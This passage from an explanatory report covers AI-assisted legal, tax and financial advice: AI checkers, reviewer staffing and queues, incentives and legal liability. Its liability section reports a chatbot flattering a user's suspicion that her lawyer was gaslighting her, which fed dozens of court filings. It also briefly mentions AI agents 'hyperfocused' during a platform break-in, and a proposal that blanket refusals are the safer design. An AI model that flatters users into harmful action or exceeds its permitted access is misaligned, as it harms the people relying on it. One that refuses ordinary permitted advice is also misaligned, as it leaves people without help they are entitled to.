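Another language model can check every draft for far less than $5, and its output can also help a person think. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, using a recommendation from one AI and written analyses from a language model. An algorithm chose which analyses to show. It tended to choose analyses that supported the recommendation when it was right and contradicted it when it was wrong, and participants made more accurate decisions.

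Checking legal text is harder. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, which could search for sources, caught 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about four in ten of its flags were right, and that share would be lower in drafts with fewer errors. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and every model struggled with the subtler errors. Newer models will do better, but a checker without access to a commercial legal database still can't read some of the cited cases.

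A high score on planted errors can also overstate how much a checker adds. Many of a model's own mistakes occur because it has learned an outdated rule or does not recognise that a fact matters. A checker trained on similar text is likely to have the same gaps and therefore approve the wrong answer.

Suppose half of the example's 300 weekly errors are slips, such as a miscopied figure, and half come from gaps that the checker shares. The checker catches 80% of slips, matching its score in testing, but only 10% of the others. The human reviewer catches 90% of slips and 50% of the others, so the reviewer's overall catch rate is still 70%.

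| | Slips | Errors from shared gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Stopped by the reviewer alone | 135 | 75 | 210 |
| Stopped by the checker | 120 | 15 | 135 |
| Then stopped by the reviewer | 27 | about 68 | about 95 |
| Stopped by both together | 147 | about 83 | about 230 |

Adding the checker stops about 20 more errors than the reviewer would alone, because the reviewer would have found most of what it catches anyway. If the checker had caught 80% of all errors, independently of the reviewer, the two together would have stopped 282, or 72 more than the reviewer alone. The errors left for the reviewer are now rarer and harder to find, and an AI has already approved the drafts. In the table, the reviewer catches 57% of the remaining errors. If inattention cuts that to 45%, the two together stop no more errors than the reviewer would alone.

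A checker from a different developer may help, but Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), who used one model family to audit another, caution that different families can still make similar errors. Giving the checker different information is likely to help more. It can compare the draft with the current text of the rule instead of relying on its training, or with the consumer's original messages to find missing facts. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes the second approach with records of witness testimony, pointing human checkers to omissions and unsupported claims. To measure what a checker adds, a service should test it on real errors that experts found in the service's past answers, and count only those it catches that the service's reviewers had missed.

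## Staffing human review

How many errors reviewers catch depends partly on whom the service provider hires, how many answers it expects them to read, and what it pays them for. Published figures on this are scarce, and many come from companies advertising their experts.

### Who can review what

A service can combine several kinds of reviewer, with less qualified staff handling routine answers and passing on the rest.

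| Reviewer | Suitable outputs | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed lawyer | Advice on someone's legal position, court documents, settlements | The licence covers one jurisdiction, and experience usually covers a few subjects |
| Tax preparer | Tax returns, deductions, credits | In the US, preparers without a credential have few rights to represent a client before the tax authority |
| Regulated financial adviser | Recommendations of investments, pensions or mortgages | The firm needs the right permission, and some UK pension transfers need a specialist |
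| Supervised paralegal | Routine housing, debt and consumer answers | Unusual cases go to a lawyer, and most US states do not let paralegals advise independently |
| Trained volunteer | Common questions that approved guidance covers | A supervisor must be available, and UK immigration and debt advice need further authorisation |
| General support staff | Missing facts, wrong names and dates, urgent deadlines | They can hold an answer back but should not approve tailored advice |

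A licence permits someone to approve an answer but doesn't show that they know the subject. A solicitor who handles company mergers may know less about tenancy deposits than a volunteer who has advised tenants for ten years. A reviewer's knowledge may also be limited to one jurisdiction. A private landlord who wants to evict a tenant applies to a tribunal in Scotland but to the county court in England, so an experienced English housing adviser could approve a well-written letter that names the wrong body.

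Reviewers also need to know the consumer's language, because a translation can lose a detail that decides the case. If a tenant writes in Polish, the reviewer has to understand the original messages as well as the draft. A service without a Polish-speaking housing adviser needs two people, one for the law and one for the language.

Intuit, which makes the American tax software TurboTax, announced in 2020 that it would match customers of its full-service product with a preparer by tax situation, state of residence and preferred language. AI now helps with the matching, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Intuit Unveils Consumer Platform, Incorporates Agentic AI Across Credit Karma and TurboTax*. A good match depends on accurate and complete information. A customer who moved from Texas to California in June but gives only the new address may get a preparer who doesn't think to ask about the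 move.

Reviewers also need training in how the particular system fails. In a survey that Mills cites, many financial firms described finding and training people with AI skills as a major challenge, but advice reviewers need narrower skills. Before starting work, they could review past drafts that contain known errors, then repeat the exercise whenever the developer changes the model.

Finally, reviewers need the power to stop the software's answers. Any reviewer, including support staff, should be able to hold back a single answer without asking a manager. Someone on every shift should be able to suspend a whole topic, and a named senior person should decide when to restart it. Suppose a reviewer notices that the software is using last year's tax threshold, which affects 50 answers an hour. If she has to wait three hours for permission to suspend the topic, another 150 answers will use the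 wrong figure. Mills advises firms to decide in advance how they will record such challenges and who will deal with them.

### Why five reviewers cannot keep up

In the worked example, the router sends reviewers 2,000 answers a week, or 50 an hour over 40 opening hours. Each answer takes six minutes to review, so one reviewer can read ten an hour and five reviewers would be busy all the time.

Five reviewers would still fall behind because questions arrive unevenly and reviewers can't work ahead during quiet periods. The standard way to estimate the delay is Erlang C, a formula that call centres use. The formula assumes that answers arrive at random around a steady average, that review times vary widely around their average, that any free reviewer can take the next answer, and that nobody leaves the queue.

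Let *r* be the number of reviewers, *s* the average review time and *a* the average number of reviewers the work would keep busy, which is 5 here. The chance that an answer has to wait is:

*C* = *T* ÷ (*S* + *T*)

where *T* = (*a*ʳ ÷ *r*!) × *r* ÷ (*r* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *a*ᵏ ÷ *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *r* − 1. The average wait before review begins is then:

wait = *C* × *s* ÷ (*r* − *a*)

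With six reviewers, *C* is 0.59 and the wait is 0.59 × 6 ÷ 1, or about 3.5 minutes. With five reviewers, *r* − *a* is zero and the queue grows without limit.

| Reviewers at work | Share of time spent reviewing | Answers that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | All, eventually | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 3.5 minutes |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 1 minute |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 20 seconds |

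When six reviewers are each idle for a sixth of the day, that idle time keeps the queue short. Five reviewers could do the same work only by being busy all day, and the queue would grow.

Staffing six desks for 40 hours a week takes 240 hours of work. After leave, breaks, meetings and training, a full-time employee might have 30 productive hours a week, so the service needs eight employees. The 1,000 hours of full review need at least 34 employees, compared with 25 if they spent every paid hour reading. If the example's $50 is the rate for a paid hour, eight employees on 40-hour contracts cost $16,000 a week. Each review then costs $8 instead of $5, which raises the minimum chance of error at which review is worthwhile from 1.8% to about 2.9%.

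Specialisation makes the wait longer. Suppose half of the answers need a tax specialist and half need a housing specialist, and the service splits its six reviewers into two teams of three. The average wait rises from 3.5 minutes to about 8.4, even though the total work is the same, because a tax reviewer may sit idle while housing answers wait. Training even a few reviewers to cover both subjects would reverse some of the increase.

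The formula also doesn't account for the hours when no reviewers are working. If 100 of each day's 400 flagged answers arrive overnight, reviewers start the morning with a backlog that takes more than four hours to clear.

### Deadlines and model updates

When reviewers are already busy, a small increase in work makes waits much longer. The team of six reviewers can read 60 answers an hour. If a model update raises the share of answers the router flags from 20% to 22%, the average wait rises from 3.5 minutes to more than nine. At 24%, the reviewers can no longer keep up. At 30%, 75 answers arrive every hour, so 120 are waiting after an eight-hour day, and someone whose answer joins the queue at closing time waits two working hours.

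If flagged questions double to 100 an hour before a tax deadline, 320 will be waiting at the end of the first day, which is more than five hours' work. To keep up, the service would need at least 11 desks and 15 employees, almost twice its normal team, for a few weeks a year. It can't wait until the queue appears to hire the extra reviewers, because they need credentials and training first. Delays also matter more at this time, because an answer that arrives after the filing deadline may be useless.

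A service can prepare for a model update more easily, because it can run the new model on last month's questions, count how many answers the router would flag, and delay the launch if its reviewers couldn't handle that many. Tax deadlines are at least predictable, so the service can recruit seasonal staff months ahead and encourage customers to file early.

### Routing that takes account of the queue

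A router with a fixed threshold sends reviewers the same kinds of answers whether they are idle or hours behind. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied this problem on social networks, where software scores each post and sends some to human moderators. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms commonly send moderators the posts that score between two fixed thresholds. This overloads moderators in busy periods and leaves them idle in quiet ones, while the software makes mistakes they could have caught.

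Lykouris and Weng recommend sending a case to a person only if the loss that review would avoid is greater than the harm from delaying other cases. Their algorithm estimates that delay from the number of similar cases already waiting. It also keeps one priority place in the queue for a case whose review would help train the software, which learns only from cases that people check. It groups cases that take a similar time to review, because a separate queue for every type would waste reviewers' time. In simulations, this approach did much better than rules that did not account for the queue.

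For an advice service, the rule adds the cost of delaying other answers to the cost of review. Suppose all six reviewers are busy and the queue will take three hours to clear. Adding one more answer delays each of the roughly 150 that will arrive in that time by about a minute, or two and a half hours in total. If an hour's delay costs a consumer $2 on average, the delays add $5 to the cost of the extra review, raising it from $5 to $10. The service should then review an answer only if its chance of error exceeds 3.6%.

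Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied language models whose answers go either straight to the user or to a pool of experts. The best policy in their model sets a higher bar for referring an answer as the backlog grows. A service that trusts its model too early stops referring answers, so it never gets the corrections that would reveal the mistake. Their algorithm therefore treats the model as unreliable until enough checked answers show otherwise. In a test on medical exam questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when experts could finish each case before the next question arrived, but it made a large difference once they fell behind.

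Both studies assume that human reviewers are always right. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, each review prevents less loss, so a shorter queue should be enough to discourage referral.

A stronger objection to using the rule for advice is that it gives people less protection on busy days, although their questions are no less serious. A taxpayer who asks the night before the deadline has no way of knowing that the service has relaxed its checks. For answers about eviction or pension transfers, the possible loss is so large that delay should almost never outweigh it. Anthropic's rule on high-risk recommendations makes no exception for a long queue. A service that has to follow it can make people wait, give them general information or turn them away, but it can't release the answers unreviewed.

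### Staffing and prices in tax services

TurboTax has the most detailed public information on a large review workforce, but nearly all of it comes from its owner, Intuit. Intuit (2025) reported a network of 13,000 experts. It says its experts spent 125,000 hours serving customers on one 15 April, the usual filing deadline. That would average almost ten hours for each of the 13,000 experts, but the two figures may come from different years.

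Intuit's job advertisement *Seasonal Tax Expert* requires a federal preparer number and an unrestricted credential as a certified public accountant, enrolled agent or practising lawyer. Mengle's *What is an Enrolled Agent?* explains that enrolled agents have passed rigorous tests and can represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service. For one recent season, Intuit accepted only applicants who had been paid to prepare at least 30 personal returns. These requirements are better evidence of reviewers' competence than a headcount is, but they don't show how many errors reviewers find.

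Intuit's *Seasonal Business Tax Associate* (2026), another advertisement, lists pay of $26.60 to $35.50 an hour. At that rate, six minutes' work costs $2.66 to $3.55 in wages. The $50 an hour in the worked example therefore leaves some room for employment costs and idle time, but it is too low to hire many lawyers.

Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, claims that human help with tax and accounting brings in at least seven times as much from customers as software alone, according to CX Dive. At the cheap end, Bramwell (2026) reports in *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax* that another Intuit product charges nothing for a federal return and $15 for a state one. That $15 would cover about half an hour of the associate's wages, with nothing left for the software.

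Intuit also claims that AI now automates data entry for 90% of standard tax forms, so that experts can concentrate on judgement. If so, the average case that reaches an expert will be harder and take longer, and a staffing plan based on last year's minutes per case will provide too few experts. *Intuit to Cut 3,000 Jobs as AI Reshapes Operations* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the company announced 3,000 job cuts in May 2026, 17% of its workforce. That implies a workforce of fewer than 18,000, so most of the 13,000 experts are probably seasonal staff not included in that figure.

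### Human advisers in an automated investment service

The best evidence on what people add to an automated financial service comes from a study of hybrid investment advice, in which software chooses the investments and a person deals with the client. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) uses records from 2014 to 2018 for about 55,000 clients of a large American service. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. One of the researchers works for Vanguard.

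An algorithm drew up each client's plan and portfolio. An adviser then explained the plan, completed the sign-up and helped with matters such as tax and debt. Wealthier clients had a dedicated adviser, while the rest shared a pool. The service assigned new clients to whichever dedicated adviser had room, and advisers close to full capacity had almost no net gain in clients. Because assignment did not depend on an adviser's skill, the researchers could compare similar clients who happened to get different advisers.

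Advisers were classed as high- or low-retention by how many of their other clients stayed with the service. Clients of high-retention advisers were about 25% less likely to quit at any given time. After three years, 90.6% of them remained, compared with 86.8% of low-retention advisers' clients. They also had more contact with their adviser (133 minutes a year, compared with 115), mainly because the adviser arranged more meetings. Low-retention advisers spent more time with clients after markets fell, but by then it was too late to keep many of them.

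The choice of adviser had no significant effect on clients' portfolios or returns, as one would expect, because the algorithm chose the investments. The study therefore measures reassurance and explanation rather than error-catching. It also did not include a group of clients without an adviser.

The service charged at most 0.30% of the client's investments a year, according to Rossi and Utkus's *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2020), or up to $2,275 on the average balance of about $758,000. InvestmentNews' *Despite the hype, future of advice is hybrid* put the price of Vanguard's software-only service at 0.20% in 2022. The 0.10% difference comes to about $760 a year on the average balance, for roughly two hours with an adviser. On a balance of $50,000 it comes to only $50, which explains why smaller investors share a pool of advisers. Human advice outside such services usually costs more.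 King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports research in which most AI tools recommended overly cautious portfolios, but fees erased much of the human advisers' advantage.

The lower quit rate among clients of high-retention advisers was worth about 0.26% of those clients' investments to the firm, or nearly $2,000 on the average balance. A provider can therefore calculate what it gains from an adviser who keeps clients, but it has no comparable figure for an adviser who finds a mistake in the plan. Telling a client about the mistake might even make them leave.

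### Staffing in legal services

AI-enabled law firms publish less about staffing. The Law Gazette reported that Garfield.Law had five employees when it opened. The firm had about 600 claims in its first year, or about a dozen a week, and the founder who checked every document could plausibly have read them alone. Public accounts don't include how long he spent on each claim, which anyone planning for a larger volume would need to know.

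The New York tenants' helpline that uses HANA is a charity. It had 15 paralegals, with one supervising lawyer for every five. Each paralegal took about 1,100 calls a year, and calls averaged more than 45 minutes, so each spent over 800 hours a year on the phone.

Supervisors can be harder to find than front-line staff. Before Citizens Advice began using the AI tool Caddy, its trainees messaged a supervisor when they had a difficult case. Stanford Law School describes a shortage of experienced supervisors that left clients waiting. AI drafts let each supervisor answer more questions but don't increase the number of supervisors.

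### Incentives to approve

Suppose the example's reviewers earn $5 for each answer they approve and nothing for those they reject or send back. They object to about 12% of routed answers, so together they lose about $1,230 a week by doing the job properly. Paying for every answer reviewed, whatever the verdict, removes that penalty but still rewards speed. A reviewer who skims each draft in two minutes would earn $150 an hour instead of $50.

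Targets can have the same effect on salaried staff. Reviewers who are told to reject no more than 5% of drafts can stop at most 100 of the 2,000 routed answers each week. Even if every rejection were right, 125 of the 225 errors in that group would get through, compared with 67 without the target. The rejection rate would also stay at 5% if the model got worse, so the manager would lose an early warning of the decline.

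Reviewers who report to a sales manager face a less obvious pressure to approve recommendations. Objecting to a recommended purchase delays or loses a sale, which hurts the manager who decides the reviewer's bonus. Yang and colleagues found that much of what a person adds for customers is emotional appeal, and a sales department could get that from a friendly adviser who never objects.

Outsourcing helps with seasonal peaks and uncommon languages, but a contractor paid per answer has a reason to hurry, and one that objects often may fear losing the contract. Its staff may also see only the draft and have no way to question the consumer or suspend a topic. A better contract would pay for time, give reviewers the full conversation and let them block an answer themselves. It would also set a minimum catch rate for planted errors and a maximum false alarm rate, so that reviewers can't meet the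 first target by rejecting everything.

### Quality teams, stop authority and outside audits

A separate quality team can re-read a random sample of approved and rejected answers without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Re-reading 100 answers a week at $5 each costs $500. The team should report to someone who isn't responsible for sales or for clearing the queue. The team works quickly and knows the service well, but it depends on the same employer as the first reviewers and may share that employer's assumptions about what counts as an error.

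Protected stop authority means that reviewers can halt an answer or a topic without losing pay or missing a target. It is the only one of the three arrangements that can stop harmful advice before it reaches the consumer. But it works only if reviewers notice the problem, and they may not trust the protection until they have seen a colleague use it safely. A service can check whether reviewers trust it by counting how often they stop a topic. If nobody has done so in a year of frequent model updates, they may be afraid to.

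An external auditor is more independent but comes less often, and the audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested the effects of this arrangement in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Some plants hired their own pollution auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. Pollution is easier to measure than the quality of advice, but an advice auditor who needs the firm's repeat business has the same reason to be lenient.

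A large service could reasonably use all three, because they find problems at different times. A small charity can't afford a separate team, but it can, at almost no cost, protect its reviewers' right to stop an answer. It could also exchange samples with another charity.

### How junior reviewers learn

Junior advisers have traditionally learned by writing first drafts that someone senior corrects. If AI writes the draft and a senior adviser checks it, the junior has no obvious part in the work. If the junior checks it, the service relies on judgement they haven't had time to develop.

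Evidence from other jobs is mixed on whether working with AI improves people's own skills. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom received AI suggestions during chats. The suggestions helped inexperienced agents most, and agents who had used them kept some of the improvement when the software was down, which suggests that they had learned from it. But Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors' detection rate for growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% when they worked without it. That study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Advice reviewers may also learn less from AI than support agents did, because agents find out quickly whether a suggestion solved the customer's problem,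 while reviewers rarely hear what happened to the consumer.

A service can give juniors some of that feedback. They could answer a share of questions before seeing the AI's draft, then compare both versions with a senior colleague's correction. They could also interview clients and learn which facts people tend to leave out. According to Stanford Law School, Caddy's team has considered AI-simulated clients for practice interviews and software that finds gaps in advisers' knowledge from the questions they ask. Both would help juniors practise, though a simulated client built on the same model as the assistant may leave out the same facts as the assistant.

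Training takes time away from the queue. In the example, eight employees with 30 productive hours a week each provide exactly the 240 hours that six desks need. If each employee spends three of their 30 hours in training, the service has to hire a ninth.

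## Who answers for harm

Reviewers will miss some wrong answers. A consumer who loses money because of one needs to find someone who had a duty of care, breached it and can afford to pay. That could be the service provider, the professional who approved the answer or the model developer, and any of them may argue that the consumer should have known better. Courts have decided very few cases about AI advice, so much of the law comes from older disputes over surveyors, banks and lawyers.

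### The service provider

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page with the correct policy.

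Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, decided the dispute. A claim for negligent misrepresentation, which English lawyers call negligent misstatement, has five parts: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was wrong or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) found that Moffatt had proved all five. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the website. The link did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to check one page of its site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total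 to C$812.02.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee had admitted in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words". The airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them. The events also predate ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was probably not generative. The reasoning should still apply to a bank's assistant that misstates the bank's own fees. It applies less clearly to a housing charity's assistant. A company that misstates its own refund policy has almost always been careless, but even a careful adviser can be wrong about unsettled housing law.

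Regulators can act before any customer proves a loss. DoNotPay, a subscription service that at one time cost $36 every two months, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered demand letters, court forms and contracts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused it of deceptive advertising. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, DoNotPay's employees had not tested the accuracy of most of the legal features, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so. The advertising implied that the service would help customers avoid problems such as missed limitation periods. Yet a customer who wanted to sue for assault could enter only a short phrase about the incident, which the software turned into a half-page letter.

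The commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to approve a settlement with DoNotPay, according to the FTC. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* required it to pay $193,000 and email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless qualified people have produced objective evidence that it does. The company must also keep complaints and test results that contradict its claims.

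The order does not require a lawyer to check any document. The payment equals about 900 annual subscriptions at the $36 price. The FTC may use it for refunds, but a customer who lost a claim because of a bad letter would have to sue to recover that loss. The same law could apply to a provider that advertises human review. If a service promises that an expert checks every answer, and the expert spends ten seconds on each, the promise may be as deceptive as DoNotPay's.

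### The reviewing professional

A consumer will usually sue the reviewer's employer, which is liable for its employees' carelessness at work and is more likely than the reviewer to have insurance. The reviewer may instead face disciplinary action and lose the right to practise.

In England and Wales, the SRA's code of conduct makes solicitors accountable for work done through the people they supervise and requires them to supervise that work effectively. The same applies to software, so Garfield.Law's named solicitors are accountable for the model's mistakes, but they don't necessarily have to read every letter. After a mistake, the SRA would examine whether the checks were reasonable for that kind of work.

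The High Court has been strict with lawyers who do not check their court papers. In *Al-Haroun*, which it decided together with *Ayinde* in June 2025, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to the SRA and said that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such errors.

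The American Bar Association (ABA) issued its first guidance on lawyers' use of generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) explains that lawyers must understand the tools' risks, protect confidential information and carefully review output before relying on it. Under the opinion, the amount of review required depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer may check a routine letter from well-tested software less closely than a court filing. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure staff are trained. Lawyers are bound by state rules rather than by the opinion, and neither applies to people who represent themselves.

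British financial regulators can also penalise the person who decided how the review would work. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which covers most firms that the FCA authorises, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban the manager, but it must prove that they didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The regime has no separate role for AI, so whoever runs that part of the business or its technology is responsible for an advice assistant. A manager who had seen catch rates fall and still raised reviewers' targets would find it hard to argue that they had taken those steps. The fine doesn't go to the consumer, who has to claim compensation from the firm.

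### One minute per answer

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Accounts of both disasters focused on the errors of operators or pilots who had little chance of understanding what the machinery was doing.

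Suppose a reviewer in the worked example has one minute per answer instead of six. In 30 hours she reads 1,800 answers, of which 54 contain a material error. If the shorter time cuts her catch rate from 70% to 20%, she stops about 11 errors and approves about 43, which cost consumers some $17,000. At six minutes each, she would have read 300 answers and missed about three errors. Her manager saves five-sixths of the review cost per answer, but the log lists her as the person who approved all 43 errors.

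The reviewer fits Elish's description well, because she did not choose the model, the pace or the information on her screen. But a licensed professional can refuse to approve work she has had no time to read, and the risk to her licence is a reason that an employer finds difficult to dismiss. If reviewers never faced consequences, some would approve answers unread even when they had plenty of time.

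Both arguments can apply at once, as they did after a 2018 crash in Arizona. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was streaming a television show. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Both the driver and the people who designed the test had a real chance to prevent the death.

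The fairest way to divide responsibility for harmful advice is by how much control each person had. A reviewer who had six minutes, the whole conversation and the power to question the consumer should answer for approving a draft she never read, but one who had a minute and only the draft should not be blamed for a missing fact. The Senior Managers Regime allows for this distinction, whereas Anthropic's policy makes the qualified person responsible without setting a minimum time for review.

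### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) brought one of the first lawsuits seeking to hold a model developer responsible for legal advice. The person who received the advice was the insurer's opponent, Graciela Dela Torre, who had long-term disability cover through her employer, the logistics company Nippon Express USA. The insurer stopped her benefits in November 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 they settled, and she gave up all claims over the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed her case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

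A year later, she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that it was final. According to the insurer, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. She followed it with 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements.

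In February 2025, the judge refused to reopen the case, finding that "second thoughts" were not a valid reason. Dela Torre then added the insurer to a separate lawsuit. By the insurer's count, she filed another 44 motions and similar papers in that lawsuit, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One filing cited a case that does not exist. The insurer attributes all these papers to ChatGPT partly because of their style and icons, which are weaker evidence than a record of the conversations.

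In March 2026 it sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for $300,000 in costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It made three claims:

- **Interference with a contract:** OpenAI knew about the settlement and induced Dela Torre to break it.
- **Abuse of process:** OpenAI helped her to use court procedures for harassment.
- **Unlicensed practice of law:** ChatGPT gave her legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence.

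The insurer also asked the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever". In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the complaint, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use a tool to do so, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. It also argued that such a complaint should be aimed at people who misuse the chatbot, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

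Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a legal aid and then describing it as a mere predictor of words, but the two positions are compatible, because a book of legal forms can also be useful without intending anything. The insurer's better reply is that OpenAI's own intent is what counts, because OpenAI is the defendant. The insurer alleges that OpenAI formed that intent through how it trained the model and knew of the chats through its monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI described its own agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

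The insurer's own timeline weakens the claim of inducement, because Dela Torre had asked her lawyer about challenging the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT. The insurer's argument that she could not have filed so many papers without ChatGPT is more persuasive, but it shows assistance, not intent. Kalish described the case as still pending on 9 October 2026.

Even if the insurer won everything it is asking for, Dela Torre would receive no compensation. She is not a party, and the insurer wants the money for its own legal bills. It also wants an order that would stop her from using ChatGPT for legal help.

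### Unlicensed practice of law

Every US jurisdiction limits the practice of law to licensed lawyers, but each defines it differently. Illinois courts count preparing court papers and giving legal advice to clients, even outside court, as practising law. Anyone may represent themselves, but Kalish points out that a friend without a licence who did what ChatGPT did for Dela Torre would plainly break the rules.

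Software companies have won some of these disputes. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court held that LegalZoom, which sells online legal documents, was not practising law when it filled in forms with customers' own answers, according to Bloomberg Government. ChatGPT can also choose the legal ground for a motion and write the argument. A non-lawyer's 1967 conviction over a best-selling guide to estate planning was overturned on free speech grounds, but a book gives every reader the same text, while ChatGPT can respond to each user's situation.

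An Illinois law from the 1800s covers unlicensed individuals, and another from 1917 covers corporations that provide legal services. The 1917 law seems to fit OpenAI better, but Kalish notes that the insurer relied only on the older one.

Laws against practising law without a licence protect clients, but enforcement usually ends in an order to stop or a penalty. The laws can sometimes also support a claim for compensation. In 1958 California's Supreme Court held a notary liable to a woman who lost most of an inheritance because he failed to have a will properly witnessed. He had drafted the will without a law licence. No comparable ruling has yet made a chatbot's developer pay a user for unlicensed legal advice.

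### Product liability and financial loss

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) proposes treating the Nippon case as a defective-product case. Under American law, a product's design is defective if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. The article's suggested alternatives for ChatGPT are built-in refusals to give tailored legal conclusions, a statement of what information the system lacks about the jurisdiction and the case, and outside vetting before release. Under this approach, a court would not have to decide whether software can practise law, and a disclaimer would not cure an unreasonably dangerous design.

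The theory has three weaknesses. First, American product liability law generally excludes financial loss that does not follow from injury or property damage, and the insurer is claiming legal costs. Second, the article presents OpenAI's change to its policy on legal advice as proof that the company recognised the danger before the harm occurred. It dates the change to October 2024, but the complaint and Bloomberg Government date it to October 2025, months after Dela Torre's motion to reopen. Third, a chatbot that refused every request for tailored advice would be safer for insurers but useless to a tenant who wants to know whether to dispute a cleaning charge.

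American courts have also hesitated to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and sued its publisher. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier rulings had treated as products and which it likened to a compass. A chatbot resembles a chart because it is a tool for making a particular decision, but most of what it supplies is text.

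The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
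- destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

The directive does not cover pure financial loss, so a saver who buys the wrong fund or a taxpayer who misses a deduction has no claim under it. A tenant who develops clinical depression after losing her home through bad advice might have a claim, if she can show that the software was defective and caused the illness. Even then, the developer could cite a 2021 ruling under the old directive, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

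Cases about physical harm may produce the first important rulings on AI advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a Californian claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. They too allege unlicensed practice, in this case of medicine, but product liability law recognises their kind of loss.

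The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims still depend on national law.

### Proposals in New York and Congress

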